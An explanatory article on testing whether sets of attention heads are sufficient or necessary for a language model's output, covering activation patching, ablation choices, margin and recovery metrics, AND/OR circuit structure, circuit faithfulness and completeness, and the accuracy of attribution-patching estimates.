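# Testing whether a few attention heads are sufficient or necessary for a language model's output

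## Attention heads, circuits and activation patching

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by studying its internal parts. Many of its findings about language models concern attention heads, small units that carry information from one word of a text to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, has 144 of them; Llama 3.1-8B has 1,024. Papers often report that a handful of heads controls one behaviour. A circuit is a set of components, together with the connections between them, that researchers propose as the cause of one behaviour. In a much-studied example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposes a circuit of 26 heads to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper calls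 this task indirect object identification.

Two kinds of experiment can support the claim that a few attention heads are sufficient or necessary for a model's output. In activation patching, the researcher copies internal values from one run of the model into another and checks whether the second run's output changes to match the first's. In ablation, the researcher removes the heads' information and checks whether the behaviour disappears. Both are easy to run, but their results depend on details that look minor: exactly where the researcher inserts the values, the choice of second prompt, and the metric used to summarize the result.

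### What a head writes, and where to patch it

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one new token at a time. Each run through the network, called a forward pass, gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. In the simplest setting, the model outputs the token with the highest logit, appends it to the text and runs again, so a ten-token answer takes ten forward passes.

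Within a pass, every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, followed by an MLP, a block that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits for the next token.

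An attention head first computes a value vector v_j = W_V x_j for each token, where x_j is the residual stream at position j. It then combines these vectors into r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, where the attention weight A_ij sets how much position i draws on position j. Finally, it multiplies r_i by its output matrix W_O and adds the product to the residual stream at position i. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer act independently and their contributions add up, so it makes sense to speak of a single head's contribution.

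Most software performs the last step for all the heads in a layer at once, stacking their r vectors and multiplying the stack by one large matrix, the layer's output projection. This gives the same sum, but one head's contribution can no longer be separated from the rest. The place to intervene (the hook point) is therefore r_i, the head's output before the projection. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) replaces this vector with the donor's and lets all other heads, positions and MLPs run unmodified.

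Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that intervened one step too late, zeroing a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output after the projection. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the head-by-head effects from that code had a correlation of 0.057 with those from a corrected version, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The faulty code's ranking looks like any other, so catching the error takes a direct test. Huang's test checks that the hook changes only one head's slice of the projection's input.

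### One patch, step by step

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) introduces activation patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should continue with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it should continue with "Rome". The paper compared the variants of the method then in use, and most of the field's present conventions come from it. *PatchLens* (2026), an account of the technique for non-experts, uses the same two prompts. Suppose a researcher suspects that eight heads carry the information about which city the landmark is in.

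1. The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and records the output vectors of the eight heads. This is the donor run.
2. The researcher runs the model on the Colosseum prompt without touching anything and notes the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". This is the target run.
3. The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again. Whenever the computation reaches one of the eight heads at the chosen position, here the last token, "in", the recorded donor vector overwrites the head's own.
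4. Everything else recomputes. Later layers read a residual stream that now contains some Eiffel Tower material, and their outputs shift accordingly. The eight heads themselves stay fixed at the donor's values, even those that sit downstream of another patched head.
5. The researcher reads the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" again.

If "Paris" is now the model's top answer, the eight heads' activations at that position carried enough information to change the answer in this context. If the answer doesn't change, the information probably took another route, or passed through the same heads at an earlier token. Patching at earlier tokens requires prompts that align token by token, so the two landmark names would need to have the same number of tokens. A researcher can also copy activations in the opposite direction, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, which tests something different.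 For large models, approximations such as attribution patching require less compute.

Wessel applied this procedure to the task of completing three-token patterns in which the third token repeats either the first or the second. With no examples in the prompt, the model Gemma 2-2B repeated the first token 1% of the time. Wessel then patched 16 of its 208 heads at the last position, using donor values from a prompt with ten examples, and that rate rose to 56%. After patching, the model could give either completion for the same prompt, depending on which rule the donor's examples followed.

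The terms vary between papers. Wessel uses "donor" and "target", Zhang and Nanda use "clean" and "corrupted", and Heimersheim and Nanda's later practical guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), uses "source" and "destination".

### Margin, recovery and flip rate

The margin is the logit of the answer of interest minus the logit of its competitor. It is positive when the model ranks that answer higher. In the running example the answer of interest is the donor's, so the margin in all three runs is logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"). Suppose it is +6.0 in the donor run, −2.7 in the target run and +3.1 in the patched run. Recovery is the share of the gap between target and donor that the patch closes:

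recovery = (patched margin − target margin) / (donor margin − target margin)

= (3.1 − (−2.7)) / (6.0 − (−2.7)) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

A recovery of 0 means that the patch did not change the margin, and 1 means that it fully reproduced the donor's margin. Recovery falls below 0 when a patch pushes the output towards "Rome" and rises above 1 when it overshoots the donor's margin. The formula only works if all three margins are computed for the same answer. Scoring the target run by its own answer would change its margin from −2.7 to +2.7 and give a recovery of 0.12. The formula also becomes unstable when the donor and target margins are close together, because the denominator is small and a stray change of a fraction of a logit looks like a large effect.

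The flip rate is the share of test cases in which the intervention changes the output to the donor's answer. The example counts as a flip if no third token outranks "Paris". Its target margin is −2.7 and its donor margin is +6.0, so the margin crosses zero at a recovery of 2.7/8.7, or 0.31. If the target margin were −6.0 and the donor margin +2.7, the gap would be the same but the margin would cross zero at 0.69. A patch with a recovery of 0.5 would flip the first pair but not the second, so the flip rate depends on the size of the model's original margins as well as on what the heads carry.

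Heimersheim and Nanda warn about binary measures for this reason. Several components usually contribute to an answer, and a binary measure can miss a substantial contributor that falls short of the threshold, or attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to push the result past it. They prefer continuous measures for exploring a model and accept binary ones for confirming a finished hypothesis. Accuracy has the same weakness in Huang's data. GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on an arithmetic task, so no ablation could lower its score further. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, where removing a head could substantially reduce the model's confidence without changing any answers.

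Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring a patch's effect by the logit difference (the margin) rather than by probability. Subtracting one logit from the other cancels the effect of any component that raises both answers equally, such as a head that favours city names in general. Probability also hides heads that work against the correct answer. In one of their tests on GPT-2 small, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 before patching, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. As a result, one head that Wang and colleagues had found to work against the correct name could not be distinguished from noise using probability, but it could using the logit difference.

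The margin can also mislead, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. A patch that only damages the model flattens its output, which lowers the logit for "Rome" along with any others the model was confident in. In the running example, damage alone could bring the margin from −2.7 to about 0, a recovery of 0.31 without any information about Paris. Looking at the two logits separately usually reveals this.

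### Why the prompts should differ in one fact

Patching reveals only the parts of a model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a prompt about the Colosseum. Patching with a donor prompt about the Louvre locates the parts that process the landmark, while a donor prompt about the Colosseum written in Italian locates the parts that process the language. Patching misses heads that do the same thing for both prompts, such as detecting that the answer should be a place, even if those heads are important.

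An older method creates the second run without a second prompt. The researcher adds random (Gaussian) noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, here "Eiffel Tower", and then restores the original activations one component at a time. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar name and found that the two methods gave different results on the same model. When they looked for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, adding noise produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping names did.

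Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training. They tested this on the name task, where a few late heads copy the correct name to the output. On normal prompts, these heads gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. After a token swap, the attention pattern was the same but with the names' roles exchanged. Under noise, the attention was split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the group of heads that influences the copying heads then gave a recovery of 1.04 after a swap and 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and the models they tested had at most 6 billion parameters. Their advice to swap tokens wherever possible has held up well, and Heimersheim and Nanda give essentially the same advice.

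Later work gives a second reason to use close pairs of prompts. A head's measured effect can depend on what the rest of the model is computing. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) isolate this dependence as an interaction term and prove that it shrinks as the prompts' activations get closer together. They ranked heads with and without the term. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. When the second prompt in the name task used three unrelated names instead, the correlation was 0.51.

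### Removing a head's information

Ablation replaces a head's output with another value and does not require a donor answer. Zero-ablation uses zero, mean-ablation uses the head's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses the head's output on another prompt drawn at random.

Replacing a head's output with zero can disrupt later layers, because the output may contain a constant part that is present on every input and that those layers have learned to work with. Wang and colleagues make this point and report that zeroing gave noisy results. Mean-ablation keeps the constant part and removes what varies across the prompts being averaged, so the choice of prompts determines which information is removed. For example, averaging over many landmark prompts would remove the particular city but keep the fact that the answer is a city. For the name task, Wang and colleagues averaged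 over sentences with three unrelated names, because averaging over the task's own sentences would have preserved the useful clue that one name occurs twice.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can damage a model's performance. The replacement deletes information, and researchers want to measure the effect of that deletion. It can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. For example, a value resampled from a prompt about Big Ben may push the model towards London, and a value that contradicts everything else in the residual stream may produce activations the model was never trained to handle. To estimate the effect of spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. For the median component in the name task, this constant did 11.1% of the damage that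 zeroing did, so most of the damage from zeroing came from spoofing. It did 17.7% of the damage from resampling and 33.0% of the damage from replacing with the mean.

In other models the choice between zeros and means has mattered much less. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed whole circuits from five newer models and found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy losses under the two methods. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), knocking out five heads of Llama-3.1-8B cut performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means. How closely the two methods agree probably depends on how far a model's average activations are from zero. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the correlation between the methods was 0.988 or more in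 five models whose averages were close to zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. Zeroing is therefore least safe in GPT-2, the source of many of the classic circuit results.

Patching with values recorded from a real run reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because it combines values from two runs that never occurred together in any natural run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r, a patch can combine one coordinate from a point on the edge with the other coordinate from another edge point, and the result can lie 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. This is harmless if later layers ignore it, but if it activates a pathway that normal inputs leave dormant, the output may then change exactly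 as the hypothesis predicted, for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds such dormant pathways to a pretrained model, so that researchers know in advance which patches mislead and can check whether a detector catches them.

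## What it means for heads to be sufficient or necessary

A set of heads is sufficient for a behaviour if its activations are enough to produce that behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour fails without them. Researchers test these claims by patching in opposite directions between a good run, which shows the behaviour, and a bad run, which doesn't. Denoising copies activations from the good run into the bad one. If the behaviour appears, the copied activations were sufficient to restore it. Noising copies activations from the bad run into the good one. If the behaviour disappears, the overwritten activations were necessary to maintain it. Ablation also tests necessity.

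Suppose the good prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the bad prompt is the same sentence about an invented landmark. Denoising eight heads tests whether their values from the good prompt make the model answer "Paris" on the bad prompt. Noising them tests whether the model still answers "Paris" on the good prompt when those heads are given their values from the bad prompt.

If the second prompt is about the Colosseum, each prompt has its own correct answer, so a single patch can test both sufficiency and necessity. Copying the heads' values from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run is denoising for "Paris" and noising for "Rome". If the output flips from "Rome" to "Paris", the heads are sufficient for "Paris" and necessary for "Rome", at least for this pair of prompts. If "Rome" becomes much less likely but "Paris" doesn't become more likely, the heads are necessary for "Rome" but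 not sufficient for "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other, and use two toy circuits to show why.

### A AND B, A OR B

In both circuits, heads A and B feed a component C, and only C connects to the output. A component's value is 1 in its good-run state and 0 in its bad-run state. C produces the behaviour when its value is 1.

| A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B | How a researcher reaches this state |
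|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Good run, no patch |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Denoise A in the bad run, or noise B in the good run |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Denoise B in the bad run, or noise A in the good run |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Bad run, no patch |

Denoising starts from the bottom row. In the AND circuit, restoring only A or only B leaves C at 0 because the other head is still in its bad state, so denoising one head at a time finds neither. Noising starts from the top row, where corrupting either head brings C down to 0, so it finds both. In the OR circuit, restoring either head brings C up to 1, so denoising finds both. Corrupting either head changes nothing because the other keeps C at 1, so noising one head at a time finds neither.

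In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues built AND and OR gates in a one-layer model with two heads that each write the value 1 when active. The model then applies a function m to their sum x. With m(x) = ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, the output is 1 only if both heads are active. With m(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output is 1 if at least one head is active. In real transformers, AND structures can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one. OR structures can arise when heads duplicate each other's work or when a backup head takes over for a missing one.

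Heads that only add their contributions can also look like an OR gate or an AND gate if the researcher counts only flips. Suppose two heads each add 4 to the margin, on top of a fixed baseline. With a baseline of −3, the margin is +5 with both heads good, +1 with one and −3 with none. One head is enough to keep the answer, so the pair behaves like an OR gate. With a baseline of −5, the margins are +3, −1 and −5, so keeping the answer takes both heads and the same pair behaves like an AND gate. A report that a head is "sufficient but not necessary" may therefore reflect how close the model was to changing its answer rather than how its heads interact.

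*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a more general result for an idealized model in which a weighted sum over several carriers of information determines a decision. If carrier i has activity α_i and weight β_i, patching it changes the sum by β_i(α_i(donor) − α_i(target)), while ablating it in the target run removes β_i α_i(target). Without further assumptions, neither quantity bounds the other, so a large patching effect doesn't guarantee a large ablation effect. When several carriers each have a large enough weighted difference between donor and target to flip the decision, patching any one of them is enough, regardless of how many others would also work.

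### Why a claim about a set needs a test on the set

Denoising A and B together moves the toy AND circuit from the bottom row of the table to the top, which restores the behaviour. Noising them together moves the toy OR circuit from the top row to the bottom, which removes it. The pair {A, B} is therefore both sufficient and necessary in each circuit. A alone is necessary but not sufficient in the AND circuit, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR circuit.

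Single-head results therefore can't establish whether a group of heads is sufficient or necessary. Screening heads one at a time with denoising would discard both heads in an AND gate, and screening with noising would discard both heads in an OR gate. Testing every combination quickly becomes infeasible as the number of heads grows. Eight heads have 255 non-empty subsets, and the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million. In practice, researchers choose a candidate set by ranking or search, then patch the whole set at once.

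A joint test doesn't show that every head in the set matters, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when you add a head that does nothing. A successful test also doesn't show that the set is the only one that would pass. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticizes reports that call a set S "the mechanism" because patching it changed the output. The experiment shows that intervening on S is enough to shift the output on average, but another set might do so equally well. The paper endorses testing in both directions as a practical step towards addressing this problem.

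### A sufficient set can be a slice through the circuit

Even a set that passes the denoising test may leave out much of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps, and bad prompts that consist of random words. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize".

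Noising shows that the two word embeddings, the head and the neuron are all necessary. Denoising one component at a time shows that only the neuron is sufficient on its own. The neuron's recorded value already includes the head's effect, so restoring it makes the head redundant in the patched run, although the head is still part of the normal computation.

Suppose a circuit has two parallel chains, A → B → C and D → E → F, whose ends combine to give the answer. Restoring B and E together is sufficient, because C and F recompute from the restored values, even though the set {B, E} omits four of the six components. Heimersheim and Nanda call such a set a cross-section of the circuit. In the extreme case, a researcher replaces the entire residual stream, at every position, after one chosen layer. Everything later then runs exactly as it did in the donor run, so recovery is 1 whichever layer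 the researcher picked. This result does not identify which heads produced the restored values.

A late set of heads can control an answer that earlier heads computed. Noising the earlier heads in the good run can reveal their contribution, provided that no other heads duplicate it.

### Sufficiency by patching and sufficiency in isolation

Researchers use "sufficient" for two tests. In sufficiency by patching, they copy the activations of a set of heads from a donor run into a target run and leave the rest of the model intact. In sufficiency in isolation, they run the model on the good prompt, ablate everything outside the set, and check whether the behaviour remains.

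During patching, the rest of the model can supply whatever the two prompts have in common, and its later components can carry the patched information to the output. The cross-section {B, E} depends on those later components. If the researcher ablates C and F, no information from B or E reaches the output, so the set passes a sufficiency test by patching but fails one in isolation.

The AND gate shows the first kind. Suppose A carries the identity of the landmark, B signals that the sentence calls for a city, and C produces "Paris" only when both are present. The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts both call for a city, so B is on in both runs. Patching A alone therefore produces "Paris", and {A} passes the patching test. In the isolation test, the researcher keeps A and C but sets B to zero, which switches C off, so {A} fails.

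The opposite result is possible when the rest of the model favours the target prompt's answer. Suppose the margin for "Paris" over "Rome" is A + B, where A comes from the heads being tested and B from the rest of the model. On the Eiffel Tower prompt A is +2 and B is +3, and on the Colosseum prompt they are −2 and −3. Patching A from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run gives a margin of 2 − 3 = −1, so the answer stays "Rome". To test A in isolation, the researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and replaces B with its average over the two prompts, which is 0. The margin is then +2 and the answer is "Paris", so A passes this test despite failing the patching test. On a continuous scale the tests agree, since A accounts for 40% of the effect in both. The answers differ because B contributes −3 in the patched run and 0 in the ablated run.

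Chang and Bergen (2025) argue in *Bigram Subnetworks* that experiments inside the full model can't establish that a circuit is sufficient, because the circuit may rely on work done elsewhere in the model. They also argue that starting from an empty model, as most isolation tests do, hides how circuits build on one another. They propose adding a circuit to a small base that researchers already understand. As a candidate for this base, they extracted subnetworks that predict the next token from the current token alone. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings made predictions that had a correlation of 0.959 with the word-pair statistics it was meant to reproduce.

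Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, chose sufficiency by patching. They studied how models match a verb to its subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". Their reason was practical: when the candidate is a single component, it is hard to define the complement that an isolation test should ablate. If G is the model's average preference for the correct verb, measured as a difference in log probabilities, they define

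necessity = (G − G after mean-ablation) / G

Yao and colleagues use recovery as their sufficiency score, which has a different scale from their necessity score. If the preference is +3.5 on one sentence and −3.5 on the other, an intervention that brings it to 0 gets a necessity score of 100% but a sufficiency score of only 50%. They look for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that reaches 50% on both scores. In this example, that means patching the group erases the preference and ablating the group halves it.

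The result of an isolation test depends heavily on what replaces the missing components. One common choice is to overwrite each connection outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run, as *MechRL* (2026) does for GPT-2 small, which has roughly 32,000 connections. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) kept 67 named heads and the late MLPs at the position where the model produces its answer. When the other heads there were replaced with averages over natural text, the margin fell from +1.13 to below zero, so the named set preserved none of the behaviour. Every earlier position still ran normally, so even a success would have covered only the last stage of the computation.

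Replacement values can also make a set look better than it is. *FlyHack* (2026) tested sets of the 604 connections in a model of the fly's visual system. When all other connections were replaced with zeros, and sets were built from the connections with the largest individual effects, a median of 320 connections was needed to reproduce the model's behaviour. When the replacements were averages over the same stimulus, a search found a sufficient set in 16 of 20 cases, with a median size of 4.5 connections. Only three of those small sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output, because the averages already carried information about the stimulus. The same problem can occur in a language model when the averages still contain the answer.

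### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The usual terms for judging a circuit come from Wang and colleagues' study of indirect objects. Each group of heads in their circuit has a particular role. To complete the sentence about Mary and John, the model has to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice ("John"), and output the other.

Duplicate-token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. Induction heads, working with previous-token heads, provide the same signal by another route. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") carry the signal to the last position, where they reduce attention to "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The remaining heads are two negative name movers, which make the correct name less likely, and eight backup name movers, which do the copying if the regular ones are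 missing. The circuit includes 1.1% of the model's pairs of a head and a token position.

To test their circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it at each position and left the MLPs intact. F(C) is the average margin of "Mary" over "John" when only circuit C remains, and F(M) is the same average for the full model M. C \ K is the circuit without the subset K.

- **Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The full model's margin was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.
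- **Completeness** requires |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit. The circuit and the model should respond alike when they lose the same heads.
- **Minimality** requires that for every component v there is some subset K whose removal makes v matter, so that |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Faithfulness tests whether a proposed circuit is sufficient on its own to reproduce the model's output. It can't detect a missing duplicate. If a model runs two identical subcircuits, C₁ and C₂, and needs only one of them, as in an OR gate, then C₁ alone is perfectly faithful. A completeness test detects the omission by removing the same set of components, K, from both the proposed circuit and the full model. When K = C₁, nothing remains of the proposed circuit, but the full model still succeeds through C₂.

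The completeness formula reduces to faithfulness when K is empty. When K is the whole circuit, it tests necessity by comparing the model without the circuit to an empty circuit. Intermediate subsets can reveal backups for particular parts of the circuit. Minimality is not part of either sense of sufficiency. Chang and Bergen point out that a whole model is trivially sufficient and necessary for everything it does, but is rarely minimal. None of the three criteria tests sufficiency by patching, because they all ablate the heads outside the circuit or remove heads from the full model.

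The indirect-object circuit did less well on completeness than on faithfulness. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads gave small discrepancies, but a greedy search for the worst subset found one of 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's margin. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but removing random subsets or whole groups easily showed that it was incomplete. The full circuit met a low bar for minimality, since every component changed the margin by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of K.

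Checking every subset is impossible, and sampling gives unstable scores. Chen and colleagues sampled five subsets for circuits from one standard search method and got an incompleteness score of 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.6. They prefer to remove the entire circuit and measure the damage, which gave a score of 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.13. This version of completeness is the same as necessity, and it loses the information from intermediate subsets.

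### Sorting connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates

Noising misses OR gates and denoising misses AND gates, so Chen and colleagues classify the connections in a circuit by running the same search once with each method. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, and one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate. A connection that both find belongs to an ADDER gate, in which each input contributes separately.

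They checked the labels on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by removing one or both connections into the same component. The table shows the remaining effect on the output as KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

| Connections kept | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| One | 0.02–0.04 | 0.27 | 0.32–0.36 |
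| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The numbers match the definitions closely. The middle row partly repeats the sorting rule, which already depends on the effects of single connections. The joint removals are more informative, especially for OR gates, where removing either connection alone has little effect but removing both eliminates the whole effect.

The gates also explain why faithful circuits are often incomplete. The smallest faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER connection but only one from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit, meaning one whose removal does the most damage, needs every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate. A search for small, faithful circuits will therefore drop the other connections to each OR gate. Searching in both directions recovered many of them. With the gradient-based method EAP, the model's accuracy was 0.39 after removing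 a 1,000-connection circuit found by noising alone, and 0.26 after removing one of the same size found using both directions.

The AND and OR labels fit the heads' functions. AND gates typically join heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needs input from both duplicate-token and previous-token heads. OR gates almost always join heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head.

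The measured proportions are less informative about the model because they seem to depend mainly on the search method. In circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect-object task, each type made up between 26% and 43% with ACDC, which tests connections one after another. About 60% were ADDER with EdgePruning, which learns which connections to keep, and about 25% were OR with EAP. ACDC's and EdgePruning's proportions hardly changed on two other tasks. Sorting connections into types also requires the two searches to return circuits of similar size. If the noising circuit is much larger, ADDER connections that didn't fit in the denoising circuit are mislabelled as AND.

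Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other gates their rule can't identify, such as XOR, which is on when exactly one input is on. Their analysis also assumes that the receiving component feeds the output directly. In an earlier version of the paper, they concede that adding the second direction did not significantly improve faithfulness. It did improve completeness, but a researcher can see that improvement only by removing the circuit as well as running it alone.

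## Ranking the heads and fixing the set before the test

The heads in the toy circuits were already identified. In a real model with a thousand or more heads, the researcher has to find the candidates first, usually by scoring every head and keeping the top k. The scores come from exact patching or a faster approximation, and errors in either carry over into the set. Testing the set on the same examples used to rank the heads also tends to overstate its effect.

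### Exact patching and its cost

Exact patching needs a separate run for each head on each example. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) scored heads this way in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text. Each image showed a row of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside, and the model had to give the letter inside a named shape. They patched each of the 1,152 heads separately, in both directions, on 200 pairs of runs, for a total of about 460,000 patched runs. A head's score was the average amount by which its patch raised the logit of the expected letter relative to that of the target run's own letter.

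This is practical at one token position with short prompts, but the compute needed rises quickly with more positions and longer prompts. Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each of 100 positions takes 120,000 forward passes for a single pair of prompts.

### Estimating every effect from one backward pass

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a shortcut that estimates all of these effects at once. It uses a backward pass, the calculation that training relies on to find how much a small change in each internal value would change a final number. Here the final number is the margin. If z is a head's output vector, the estimate is

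estimated change in margin = (z_replacement − z_current) · ∂margin/∂z

Suppose that a head's output is (1.0, 2.0) in the Colosseum run and (3.0, 1.0) in the Eiffel Tower run, and the gradient of the margin is (0.5, −0.2). The estimated change in the margin is 2.0 × 0.5 + (−1.0) × (−0.2) = 1.2, so patching this head should raise the margin from −2.7 to about −1.5. Three passes are enough to compute this estimate for every head at every position. A forward pass on the donor prompt gives the replacement values, and a forward and a backward pass on the target prompt give the current values and gradients. Nanda estimates that the GPT-2 XL example takes about 30,000 times less compute this way.

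The same formula estimates the effect of mean-ablation if the replacement is the head's average output. Removing a head that supports the answer lowers the margin, so that head gets a negative value, and researchers flip the sign to get an importance score.

The formula assumes that the margin responds to the head's output in a straight line all the way from the current value to the replacement. Nanda found this a decent approximation for small pieces of the model, such as the output of one head, and a bad one for an entire residual stream. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two situations in which the estimate misses components that matter:

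- **Saturated attention.** If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change to its query (the vector that determines what it looks for) has almost no effect. The gradient is then close to zero, even though swapping in a different query could move the attention to another token.
- **Cancellation.** A component may raise the margin by 3.0 directly and lower it by 2.5 through later layers, a net effect of +0.5. If the approximation overstates the second part by 20%, the estimate is zero.

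Overlooking an important component is a worse error in the ranking than placing an unimportant one too high. Kramár and colleagues recommend checking the top-ranked components in order by exact patching, which exposes false alarms but doesn't test components whose estimated effect was near zero. To look for important components among those, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and use the results to put a statistical bound on how large a missed effect could be.

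### How accurate the shortcut is

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) contains the most detailed check on attention heads. It examines how Qwen3-14B, a model with 1,600 heads, assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The model picks from 5,651 codes and writes each one a character at a time, so it chooses one token at each step. The first letter of a code such as N18.9 indicates a broad clinical area. At ten first-letter decisions, all in one summary, Saha Roy measured the exact effect of ablating every head and compared the results with the estimates.

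The correlation was only 0.36, and the 20 heads with the highest estimates had 48% of the effect of the true top 20. The cause was a bug that cut the gradient at every layer, so the estimate included what a head wrote directly to the output but not its effects through later attention layers. Saha Roy noticed the problem when the same code returned zeros for every position except the last. With the gradient intact, the correlation rose to 0.84 and the estimated top 20 had 92% of the true top 20's effect.

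Even the corrected estimates were much better at finding the strongest heads than at ordering the rest. They identified 16 of the true top 20, but the rank correlation over all 1,600 heads was 0.51. Some of the ordering error is unavoidable because repeating an identical forward pass changed the margin slightly. Saha Roy could not distinguish single-head effects below about 0.14 nats (the natural-log units of the margin) from zero, and most heads have effects smaller than that, so their order means little.

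Other models have given both better and worse results. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.983 between estimated and exact effects in Llama-3.1-70B, and the two rankings shared 19 of their top 20 heads. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots and found a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089, indistinguishable from zero, in π0.5. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes such failures to the curvature that a straight-line estimate leaves out. On the same name task, its theory predicts large errors in Pythia-410M and small ones in GPT-2. A good result in one model is therefore weak evidence that the estimates will be accurate in another, so it is sensible to patch every head exactly on a few examples before relying on them.

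### Why some head always ranks first

Some head will always rank first, even if no head affects the behaviour. If 1,000 heads all have a true effect of zero and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.32 on average, which looks like a real effect. Using more examples reduces this problem because it reduces the measurement error.

They don't help with heads that have a real effect on the margin at every position. To see how common these are, Saha Roy applied the scoring procedure at 2,000 positions in ordinary prose, at least eight tokens from any diagnosis code. The "answer" at each position was a random letter, so there was no real decision to measure. The procedure still declared 309 heads positive and 282 negative, too many to explain by chance, because it used a statistical correction meant to keep false discoveries to about 5% of those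 declared. Saha Roy attributes the result to some heads sharpening or flattening the model's preferences among letters in general, which moves the margin of any letter anywhere.

The fix was to subtract each head's average score at these empty positions from its average score at real decisions. When Saha Roy tested half of the empty positions against the other half, the adjusted score produced no discoveries.

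| Hypothetical head | Score at decisions | Score at empty positions | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the decision | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Equally active everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| More active elsewhere | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

The subtraction did not change the ranks of the top ten heads for the first-letter decision in Saha Roy's list. The top 40 heads at decisions and the top 40 at empty positions had only one head in common. This shows that the leading heads' high ranks were not due to a general effect on letters.

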